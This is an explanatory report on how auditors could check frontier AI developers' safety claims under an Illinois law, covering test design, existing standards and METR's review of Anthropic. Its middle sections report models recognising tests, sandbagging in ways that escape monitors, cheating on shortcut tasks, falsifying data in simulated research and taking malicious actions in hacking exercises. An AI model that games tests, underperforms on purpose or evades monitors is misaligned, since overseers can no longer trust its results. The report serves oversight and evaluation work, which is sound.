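Akhtar and colleagues want test designers to decide in advance when to revise or retire a test. For a test of dangerous capabilities, a developer could promise to prepare a harder replacement once any model scores 70%, and to run both versions on the same models for a while. Auditors could then see how the old and new scores relate. Without that overlap, a developer could replace a test its model failed with one it passed, and nobody could tell whether the new threshold was weaker.

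### What a standard could fix

The developer's original criterion was a score below 25% on its 200 tasks. A standard could turn it into something like this:

Staff will draw at least 740 tasks at random from a documented pool and record which tasks are related. They will test the model without production safeguards, allow ten attempts per task, and count a task as passed if any attempt succeeds. The model is below the threshold only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its pass rate, adjusted for related tasks, is below 25%. Staff will keep every answer and record the model version, harness, settings and cost.

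Auditors with the same records should nearly always agree on whether the model met this criterion. They could recalculate the interval, read a sample of the answers and rerun some tasks. A second run would not give identical answers, so the standard should also specify how large a difference needs an explanation.

Other parts of the test are harder to put into a rule.

| Part of the test | What a standard can specify | What still needs judgement |
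|---|---|---|
| Tasks | How staff draw them from the pool | Whether the pool represents the danger |
| Elicitation | A minimum effort, and a full record of the set-up | Whether a better set-up would reveal much more |
| Threshold | How to treat results close to it | How much danger it represents, and how much is acceptable |
| Replacement | A score that triggers a review | Whether the new test is as demanding as the old one |

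A standard can still make these judgements easier to examine. It could require outside specialists to review the pool of tasks, and require a team with no stake in the release to spend a fixed time trying to beat the developer's score. If that team raised the score from 20% to 22%, the auditor would have some reason to trust the original result. A rise to 60% would oblige the developer to give its users stronger safeguards, however carefully its staff had followed the standard.

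## What if the model recognises the test, or the developer trains for it?

Suppose a standards body adopted the 25% criterion for cyberattacks and published the tasks so that every auditor could use the same ones. Within a year, models might recognise those tasks as a test and behave differently, or developers might have trained their models on them. Auditors could still calculate every score correctly, but the scores would no longer measure the same thing.

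### Models can often tell

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed each model 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was.

The results are given as an AUROC, which here is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

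A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Testers usually look for unprompted recognition in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this can miss much of it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six models with public weights. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity could distinguish test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model. But at least 93.9% of each model's written outputs showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which outputs showed any.

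Developers now publish test-recognition rates in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's safety tests. The table's GPT-6 Astra figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The Claude figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026) about Anthropic's card.

| Model | What the testers counted | Rate | Earlier model |
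|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Stated awareness in simulated coding work | 9.6% | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Stated awareness in safety tests by the outside evaluator Apollo Research | 41.1% | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs of awareness linked to a choice the model made | 43% | 36% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

All three rates rose, but they measure different things, so the table can't show which of Astra and Mythos recognises tests more often. cheema also complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much test awareness changes Mythos's behaviour, or in which direction.

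### Does recognition change the results?

The most direct experiments keep the task the same and change only what the model is told about it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, then added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The added line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative because it took a couple of days and used the condition that had seemed most informative in earlier tests.

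Two OpenAI researchers, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. All six models in the study also did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose, so a company could fail a test partly because its model misunderstood the test's purpose.

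Research on what models write in their reasoning is just as divided. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But according to Bharadwaj, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that such statements are associated with inflated safety scores.

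Models' statements about being tested may be a poor guide to whether testing changes their behaviour. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write code in a slightly different style during tests. When the researchers removed every detectable mention of testing from the models' reasoning, a difference of 7 percentage points remained in the main model and 65 points in a smaller one. The experiment shows that behaviour can change without any visible sign, but it doesn't show that this happens often, because the researchers had trained the models to change their style.

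The auditor's identity might also affect a result. Krywko's September 2026 article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company employee.

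In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That difference is too large to be due to chance. Yet Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because its outputs so often mentioned being tested and Apollo had only three days. Heidari and colleagues mention another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model for a similar reason, the equivalent of a disclaimer in accounting.

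Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. UK AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected the model's actions.

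### Deliberate underperformance

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. This matters most in tests of dangerous abilities. If a model could complete 40% of a test's cyberattack tasks but completed only 20%, its users would get weaker safeguards than the developer had promised.

Training can make a model sandbag even if the model has no secret plan to do so. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) notes that clumsy attempts to remove a dangerous ability can teach a model to hide it instead, and that a dishonest developer could train a model to underperform.

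OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag when instructed to, in ways that escaped monitors built to detect it. The news site Transformer quotes the company as writing that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". This is evidence that Astra can sandbag, but not that it tends to, although Transformer also quotes an OpenAI researcher who is "very worried" that it already sandbags on safety tasks it dislikes. Auditors therefore have another reason, besides weak elicitation, to trust a high score on a danger test more than a low one.

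### Training on the test

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured its effect on a small model. The researchers trained one copy on 15,000 ordinary examples and another on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three repetitions of six complete benchmarks, about 13,700 items in all.

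The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% for the clean one. Its score on one mathematics competition rose from 21.7% to 40%, but on another it stayed at 77.5%. Cheating raised the average with few resources, but a third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, did better, averaging 61.2%.

Developers can also train a model on test questions by accident, because they use huge collections of web pages as training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found that 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, appeared in one widely used collection. Bean and colleagues point out that developers who keep choosing methods that raise their score on a test can end up fitting their models to it without training on its questions.

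*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives a possible example. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on 89 programming tasks and 62.5% on 89 modified ones. With so few tasks, this gap is near the limit of what chance could explain, and the modified tasks may have been harder. The paper also reports more direct evidence that one model, when asked to list its instructions, gave details that appeared only in a hidden test.

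The effect of training on a test depends on what the test measures. If a developer trained its model to refuse 300 published harmful requests, the model could pass a refusal test that used them and still answer other harmful requests. In a test of dangerous abilities, leaked answers would raise the score and make the model look more dangerous than it was, so an honest developer might have to add safeguards it didn't need.

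A model that can search the web may find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a public test of web research and decrypted the test's answers.

### Reporting the most convenient result

A developer can also mislead people without changing the model, by running several tests and publishing only the best result. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game. One study it cites found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4.

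Selective reporting can mislead even when every published number is accurate. Suppose a model's true pass rate on cyberattack tasks is 27%, and the rule requires a score below 25% on 200 tasks. The model has about a 24% chance of scoring below the threshold by luck. If the developer runs five versions of the test with different tasks and reports only the lowest score, that chance rises to about 74%.

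An auditor who checks only the published result will find nothing wrong. It is better to compare the result with the developer's computing records and ask about every run missing from the published result. A standard could help by requiring developers to register each test before they start it.

### Public tests or secret ones?

Results from a fixed public test are the easiest to compare and to challenge, because every developer answers the same questions, outsiders can repeat the work, and a company that fails can point out a badly written task. But making the test public also lets developers train for it and gives models more chances to learn to recognise it. Secret questions that change every year avoid much of this, but then a fall in the score from 30% to 20% might mean only that the new questions were harder.

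One remedy is a private test set. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) explains that this prevents direct copying as long as the questions stay isolated. A private set does not help if a model has memorised the public facts behind a question, or has seen so many similar questions that it can skip the intended reasoning. A model can also recognise that it is being tested, even when the test is private.

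Another approach is to fix the procedure and vary the content. Before scoring, the tester chooses changes that shouldn't affect difficulty, such as new names and numbers, then reports results for the original and altered questions side by side. A large gap suggests memorisation. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested three frontier models on newly generated questions and found fewer signs of memorisation than with existing benchmarks.

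Evidence from real use addresses recognition more directly. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method in which a new model continues past conversations that have had identifying details removed. OpenAI used a version of it on 54,218 of its own employees' coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra's advantage was about as large among tasks where neither model mentioned being tested, so stated awareness is less likely to explain the result. When another model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

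However, real use contains few examples of the worst dangers. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that sampling ordinary interactions doesn't help people anticipate new problems. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) suggests that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable, because a model placed in a very high-stakes situation can reasonably suspect a test.

The last remedy is to examine the model's internals. Researchers can look for signs that it has recognised a test, or suppress those signs and see whether its behaviour changes. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes Anthropic doing this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed some of the relevant features, the model mentioned testing less and misbehaved more. This suggests that recognising tests had improved its results, but suppressing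 features can also disrupt a model in other ways. Heidari and colleagues found that strong interventions of this type could make a model return empty answers.

| Remedy | Cost to reproducibility | Cost to fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Outsiders can't repeat the test | The company can't check the questions for mistakes |
| Fixed procedure, new content | Scores shift with the difficulty of each version | One company may get a harder version than another |
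| Evidence from real use | User conversations are private, so usually only the developer can rerun the analysis | Companies with different customers face different tests |
| Examining internals | Results depend on the tool and on access to the model | A company may have to answer for a signal that nobody has fully validated |

A standard could reduce some of these drawbacks by combining the methods. For the cyberattack criterion, it could include the procedure and 200 practice tasks in its published text, while the auditor keeps the tasks used for scoring secret. When the auditor replaces those tasks, it would run the old and new ones side by side for a while, then publish the old ones. A company that failed could inspect the disputed tasks in confidence and have an independent expert remove any that were faulty.

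None of this would stop a model from recognising the test. The standard could therefore require the auditor to report how often the model showed signs of recognising it, repeat part of the test in a more realistic setting, and withhold a conclusion if the results differed too much. Someone would still have to set the threshold for that difference, and the research so far is too divided to support a specific number.

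## Which written methods exist, and what does each one fix?

An auditor checking a 25% threshold for cyberattacks in 2028 will need to know, for example, how many weeks the work should take and whether they can demand to test the model or only to read the developer's records. The Illinois Act does not answer these questions. No single document covers them all, but several organisations have published partial answers that an auditor could cite as evidence of best practice.

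### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues made the most detailed proposal in a January 2026 paper that defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Its authors work at more than 20 organisations, none of them a frontier developer. An auditor could use that breadth to help argue that experts accept the levels. But several of those organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess models themselves and could gain from a rule that required deep audits. According to the paper, its authors also do not each endorse every claim in it.

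| Level | Duration | Access to AI systems | Access to the company | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, with safety filters on or off | Written statements, an organisation chart, interviews with key staff | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems, samples of training and test logs | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
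| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data, with continuous monitoring | Any system, process, decision or relevant employee | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware | Unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year |

The paper calls its cost estimates very uncertain. It recommends that every frontier developer reach at least AAL-1, and that those with the most advanced models reach AAL-2 soon.

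Suppose a developer claims that its new model scored below 25% on its cyberattack test and that staff followed the company's framework when they released it.

At AAL-1, the auditor would run its own private tests through the API, try some attacks on the safeguards, and ask a few senior people about who approved the release. This could reveal that the model writes working attack code under standard test methods, or that the company's documents plainly contradict its policy. But the auditor would accept most of the company's statements without checking them. It would probably miss abilities that take skill to bring out, differences between the paperwork and what staff did, and any model the company had not mentioned.

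The paper's sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that in three weeks "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Accountants use this kind of wording for limited assurance. The paper concedes that such work would not count as an audit under some other professions' standards. Because the Act requires an audit, an Illinois auditor who stopped at AAL-1 would be taking a risk.

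At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. It reruns a sample of the developer's own tests, looks for signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity, and compares release checklists with what staff describe in interviews. It also checks statistically that the model it tested is the one customers use. These steps can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. In the earlier example of faulty test logs, an AAL-2 auditor would probably have found the truncated answers if the biological test was in its sample. The auditor still assumes that the parts it sampled are typical and that the developer is not actively deceiving it.

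An AAL-3 auditor sees major decisions as the company makes them and tracks computing power closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. The auditor should therefore detect most concealment. But according to the paper, someone who thought the company would exploit any opening would probably not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

AAL-4 is meant to satisfy that sceptic. Its methods include dismantling hardware samples to look for tampering and paying whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power. The level is modelled on arms control, and the paper suggests that the United States and China might one day need such checks to verify an agreement on AI safety.

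In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as achievable and projected that AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in confidentiality arrangements and standard methods. It gave early and late 2027 as possible dates for the upper levels, provided that significant investment started soon.

### Using the levels in Illinois

The Illinois Act does not specify a level of assurance, so readers would not know the level unless the audit report named an AAL. The level could also differ from one of the developer's duties to another. An auditor might reach AAL-2 on whether the promised tests took place but only AAL-1 on whether a statement about cyberattacks was misleading, and reporting the two levels separately would help readers.

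An ordinary Illinois audit cannot reach AAL-3, regardless of the technology available, because AAL-3 requires someone other than the company to pay the auditor, and Illinois developers hire and pay their own auditors.

Cost may also matter, since an AAL-2 audit could cost as much as the maximum Illinois penalty for a first violation, which is $1 million. A developer that cared only about the penalty might see little reason to buy an audit, although a company of this size also has its reputation and customers to consider.

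The levels leave a good deal to the auditor's judgment. The paper does not specify how many tests or interviews make an adequate sample at AAL-2, so two firms could both claim that level after one had rerun three tests and the other thirty. Each level also combines the length, breadth and depth of the work, so it is unclear which level applies to a six-month study with deep access to a single model.

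Under the paper's method, auditors take their criteria from the company's policies, applicable regulations and "industry best practices". An auditor who cited the paper to establish best practice would therefore still need another source for what best practice is.

### What each kind of access makes possible

Testers classify access by how much of the system they can see. With black-box access, they send prompts and read the outputs. White-box access lets them examine everything, including the model's weights and internal activity. Gray-box access is anything in between.

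The right amount of access depends on the claim being checked. The table applies the kinds of access in Brundage and colleagues' paper to questions an Illinois auditor might ask.

| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does the public service refuse dangerous requests? | Black-box access with the filters on |
| What could a thief do with the model? | A version without safeguards |
| Did staff run the tests they recorded? | Raw test logs and permission to rerun some tests |
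| Is the model hiding an ability? | Access to its internal activity, and perhaps permission to retrain it |
| Did the company train a model it has not disclosed? | Complete records of its computing power |

Only the raw logs and the computing records are clearly "materials" under the Illinois Act, so an auditor who wants the rest should try to get access to it written into the contract.

Developers reasonably worry that deep access could leak trade secrets or dangerous information. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, or run tests inside a secure environment. The environment should also keep the developer from seeing the auditor's questions, because the company could train its next model on them. The non-profit OpenMined has tried software that protects both sides this way with Anthropic and UK AISI, but only on small systems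 that were not in commercial use. Illinois lets developers impose security rules on auditors but has no rule to keep an auditor's tests private.

### What evaluators and developers each wrote

In December 2025 a group of organisations that test AI, including Transluce and METR, launched the AI Evaluator Forum. Its voluntary standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for third-party assessments, covering the assessor's independence and access, and the openness of the arrangement. The parties need to settle these before the work begins. An evaluator could use AEF-1 when negotiating a contract and refuse a job that fell short, much as an accountant declines an engagement that lacks the preconditions. AEF-1 does not specify which tests to use or what score is a pass, so an assessment could meet it and still use a poor test.

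The developers' own account is the Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report, which describes how its member companies arrange outside assessments "where appropriate". Under most developers' frameworks, internal teams first assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders can support either stage by confirming a result, adding an independent method or supplying expertise the company lacks.

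The words "where appropriate" let the company decide whether it needs an outsider, a choice Illinois developers will not have from 2028. The report also describes the practices of the companies being assessed, whereas the Illinois clause is about the auditor's conduct. The report would still be useful in court as evidence of what the industry did in 2025, although under the reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*, a judge could accept that evidence and decide that the industry had been too lax.

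### NIST's drafts on testing

An auditor would probably start with guidance from NIST for the mechanics of a test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft is about automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and marks the answers. It covers how to define a test's purpose, choose a benchmark, run the test, and analyse and report the results.

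The draft is voluntary, and NIST calls its practices "preliminary". NIST also asked readers which of them were existing best practices and which were still emerging. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST seems not to have published a final version by early December. A lawyer who cited the draft as settled practice would have to address NIST's uncertainty.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan, has already built on it in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators. AISI (2026) announced in July that this is the Network's first best-practice document.

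Some of its advice would have prevented mistakes described in earlier sections. When software marks the answers, evaluators should compare its marks with human judgements on a representative sample. In the biological test, this check would have revealed that correct answers were marked wrong because the software had cut them short. Evaluators should also record every change they make to a test, why they made it and how it affected the score. An auditor could then see whether a developer had kept adjusting the test until the model fell below the threshold.

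The guidance is also relevant to the argument over harnesses. Under it, evaluators should always mark every model the same way, but should look for the prompts and settings that suit a model best when they want to know what it can do. An auditor could cite this passage against a developer that had tested its model for danger only in a standard harness.

The document's omissions are more important for Illinois, because a frontier developer's most important evidence often comes from tests it wrote itself, with the model working as an agent. The document is written for evaluators who use existing tests, and it doesn't cover how to build new ones or interpret the results. It also excludes red-teaming, tests of what models tend to do rather than what they can do, and studies of how much a model helps people. Tests of agents are excluded too, although many of the practices apply to them, and the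 document refers readers to METR and others for details.

NIST has started to fill one of these gaps with a second draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801, 2026), which it opened for comment on 24 November. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which American agencies now write instead of "AI".) Uplift is how much more successful people are at a task with a model's help than with, for example, an internet search. It is closer to the real danger than a score on written questions, because it measures what people achieve. Comments are open until 22 February 2027, so an auditor may have a final version by 2028.

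A general standard would not necessarily give auditors more detail. In its outline for a standard on AI testing, NIST explained that it did not expect the draft to prescribe particular methods, because the methods were changing too fast. The draft would instead provide a framework for choosing tests.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has more legal weight than any of these. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models, which the EU's AI Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds companies either way, and following the Code is a recognised way to show compliance.

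Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network notes. A test has internal validity if its result reflects the model rather than a fault in the set-up, and external validity if the result would hold outside the test. Under the Code, testers should also try as hard to draw out a model's abilities as a realistic attacker would.

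Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model. These evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models and suitable security. The two main exceptions are for a model that is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, and for a developer that searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the added uncertainty. Illinois has no such exception.

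The Code defines best practice as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best available at the time. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Signatories' evaluations must be at least state of the art, so a developer that tests its model the same way its competitors do could still fall short.

An Illinois developer might cite these definitions to argue that "best practices" means only the industry's accepted methods. The argument has some force, because lawmakers or experts who want the higher standard can name it explicitly, as the Code does. But the European definition describes what developers accept, and an Illinois court would be deciding how auditors should work.

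The Code does not specify which tests to run or how reproducible the results must be. Developers define the level of risk they will accept, subject to the Commission's scrutiny. The Code requires outside evaluations, which can end in a score or a list of concerns, but it does not require an auditor to conclude whether the company complied.

### Certificates for management systems

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. A company that adopts it must set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI, and choose controls from a list, explaining why it left out any others. It must also audit itself and have senior managers review the results. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

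The standard applies to any organisation that builds or uses AI, from a hospital to a frontier developer, so it can't be specific about catastrophic risks. One developer could set its cyberattack threshold at 25% and another at 75%, and both could be certified if they followed a proper process. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. A reader should check whether it covers the training of new models or only the products on sale.

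ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, adds AI-specific rules on competence and audit time to the general standard for certification bodies, under which certificates usually last three years with yearly checks in between. It goes further than the other documents in regulating who may audit and how their organisation must be run, but it offers little guidance on evidence. An Illinois auditor could borrow its rules on competence and impartiality but would need another source for deciding whether to rerun a test.

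Europe is preparing a related standard, *prEN 18286*, for companies whose AI systems count as high-risk under the AI Act. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns how a company organises itself. An annex to the draft matches its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001, which should save companies that use both some duplicated work.

### AIUC-1 and the agents that businesses buy

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, such as a customer service system that can issue refunds. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for such agents. AIUC-1's requirements cover security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and harm to society. To keep its certificate, a business must be audited every year and have outsiders test the agent at least every three months.

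The frequent testing is a strength because models and their settings change quickly. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to list the conditions on which each conclusion depends, and want the conclusion to lapse automatically when those conditions change. An Illinois report could, for example, state that a conclusion holds only for a particular model version with its filters running.

The publisher revises AIUC-1 regularly, so an auditor has to state which version it used. The publisher has mixed incentives because it gains when more businesses seek certificates but, as an insurer, loses money if certified agents cause expensive accidents.

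AIUC-1 has limited use for a frontier developer because it examines an agent in the form customers use. An airline's refund agent might resist every attempt to trick it even though the underlying model, without the airline's restrictions, could plan a cyberattack.

### Practices still missing during development

Most of these documents assume that the main risks begin when customers get access. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published by the British institute AISI in October 2026, warned that dangers were now appearing earlier, while companies were still developing their models. It also warned that recent progress had outpaced several of the practices developers rely on to manage risk, and set out the technical practices and controls that AISI considered most urgent.

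AISI wants to work with developers on practices that might later inform formal standards, and is not trying to impose requirements. An auditor should therefore treat the list as good evidence that experts considered these practices necessary in October 2026, but as weaker evidence that anyone had established them.

That month, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published a more concrete document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It gives ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices address incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits, without anyone instructing it to. They cover preparing, monitoring, shutting the activity down, restarting safely and reporting what happened.

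Some of them would be easy to turn into audit criteria. Under practice 7, for example, staff should verify and strengthen containment before they let an agent resume work. Suppose an agent in training reached the internet through a forgotten connection. An auditor could check the dates to see whether someone confirmed that the connection was closed before training restarted. It would be harder to judge whether the new containment was strong enough.

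Developers are also writing guidance. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The company says it is building towards full safety cases, and offers early guidelines, which it calls "best practices", on safeguards, operations and investigating incidents. These guidelines are one developer's view of how developers should behave, but an auditor could use them as criteria if OpenAI adopted them in its framework.

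GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) would help an auditor compare one company with others. It surveys five practices, including filtering dangerous material out of training data and monitoring users, and describes how developers apply each one and how well it seems to work. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) argues that assessors placed inside a company can examine risks that depend on its internal systems. Embedded assessors would suit the period before release, when an auditor who visits once a year might arrive long after an incident.

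### Where the documents fall short

In this table, "yes" means a document gives specific rules or detailed advice, and "partly" means its guidance is general or covers only some cases.

| Document | Auditor conduct | Access | Test method | Criteria for the developer | Report content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| AEF-1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
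| Frontier Model Forum report | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | No | No | Yes, for automated benchmarks | No | Partly, for test results |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, but developers set the acceptable risk | Partly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | No | No | Yes, for management processes | No |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
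| AIUC-1 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, for agents | Partly |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | No | No | No | Yes, for incidents | No |

The criteria column has the most gaps. Five of the nine documents set no criteria, and the other four don't settle how dangerous a frontier model is allowed to be. An auditor could combine AEF-1's conditions, the evidence required for AAL-2 and NIST's advice on benchmarks into a respectable way of working, but couldn't use it to determine whether the developer should have set its cyberattack threshold at 25% or 10%.

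## What have outside reviews of frontier developers shown so far?

Nobody has yet carried out an audit like those Illinois will require from 2028. The closest cases are voluntary reviews, in which a developer shows outsiders confidential information and lets them publish conclusions. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has done many of these. Its most thorough review, published on 5 November 2026, examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic.

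A company whose models help speed up the development of their successors could reach dangerous capabilities before its safeguards are ready. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this acceleration, and its Risk Reports discuss how close the company is to it.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving compared with an earlier period, and how much of the change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had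 free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that the data covered unreleased models and included employee surveys. But METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared two growth rates:

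acceleration = yearly growth since October 2025 / yearly growth from March 2024 to October 2025

A result of 2 would mean that Anthropic now makes two years of its earlier progress in one year.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
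| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The benchmarks were also increasingly saturated, and they covered well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work may have been slower or faster.

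METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but thought that other factors had contributed in late 2025. The 80% figure is much weaker evidence than the growth rates, because METR had no version of Anthropic without AI to compare against and had to weigh interviews, surveys and other internal data against each other.

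### The missing evidence

Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

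Anthropic's reason is plausible. An estimate of how much a new training method helped would tell competitors which method to copy, and faster competitors could increase the risk. But METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different figure.

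In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warned in September that the field could not develop safety standards if it relied on opaque judgement. Companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly check, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore thought that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature given the state of the science. The November assessment supports this concern. METR's methods might be a good starting point for a standard on measuring acceleration, but other experts can't improve the parts that are hidden from them.

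### What Anthropic had told the public

Anthropic wrote in its August Risk Report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate, in a private version that METR saw, was just below 2, and that the company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

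METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration in R&D. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's policy.

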